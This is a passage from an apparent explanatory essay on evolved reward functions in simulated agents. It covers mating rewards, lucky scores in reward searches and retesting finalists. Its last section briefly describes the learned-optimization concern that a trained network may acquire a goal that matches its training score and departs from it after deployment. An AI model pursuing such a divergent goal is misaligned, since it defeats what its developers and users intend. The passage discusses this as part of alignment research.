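Griffioen and colleagues set all these rewards by hand, so their experiment doesn't show that evolution would leave out a drive to mate. But learning would fail for the same reason under an evolved reward that counted only energy. A child brings its parent no energy, so the agent could never learn from experience that mating is worthwhile. The reward itself has to make mating attractive. Selection should strongly favour a reward for mating, because agents without one leave few offspring. Griffioen and colleagues propose adding the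 size of this reward to the genome.

That would work only if the population survived long enough and the reward function had a term for mating. Other simulations haven't tested whether a drive to mate would evolve. Elfwing and Doya rewarded their robots for mating from the start, and in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds births happen without any decision by the parent.

### Lucky rewards

Learners trained with the same reward function score differently by chance, so a search that keeps the highest scorer among many candidate functions tends to pick one whose score was partly luck. This error grows as the search compares more candidates and gives each one fewer runs.

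*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* measured each candidate's fitness as an average over six training runs. The variation between learners trained on the CMA-ES reward in the final tests suggests that such an average has a standard error of nearly 0.06. If 100 equally good candidates had errors of this size, the top three would look about 0.12 better than they really were. When the three CMA-ES finalists were retested with 20 new runs each, their fitness fell by about that much, 0.13 on average.

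Luck explains that fall well, but not why the three finalists from the random search rose by 0.06. The new runs may have had easier starting conditions, in which case the CMA-ES finalists had been even luckier than their fall suggests. Candidates in the same generation also shared their random numbers, so the whole generation may have had an easy set.

Booth and colleagues' data contain a similar case. They chose a reward under which one algorithm avoided hunger for 232,000 of a million steps and another for 107 steps. In 30 further runs, the two algorithms averaged about 139,000 and 15,000 steps. The difference was real, but choosing the most extreme example had made it look nearly twice as large.

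The remedy is to retest the leading candidates with new random numbers before choosing a winner. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so doing it for a few finalists takes far fewer runs than doing it for every candidate. The CMA-ES and random searches together used 1,560 training runs, of which only 120 were retests. Those retests reversed the order, moving all three random-search finalists ahead of all three from CMA-ES.

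Populations with endogenous fitness retest their rewards automatically, because each descendant lives a new life under a similar reward. A lucky ancestor may have many children, but they won't all be as lucky. A search that stores the best score ever seen doesn't retest the reward that earned it unless someone adds that step.

### An analogy for trained AI systems

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, use evolved drives as an analogy. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares training a neural network to evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people want food, sex and status, and many use contraception. Similarly, training selects a network for its score, but if the network comes to pursue a goal, that goal may agree with the score during training and depart from it later. The main difference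 is that an evolved reward is a separate, inherited part of the agent. The outer loop changes this reward between lifetimes, and the agent uses it to learn behaviour within a lifetime. Ordinary training directly adjusts the weights that produce behaviour, often millions of times, without first building a reward function inside the network, so any goal the network acquires need not be a distinct part that someone could read or replace.
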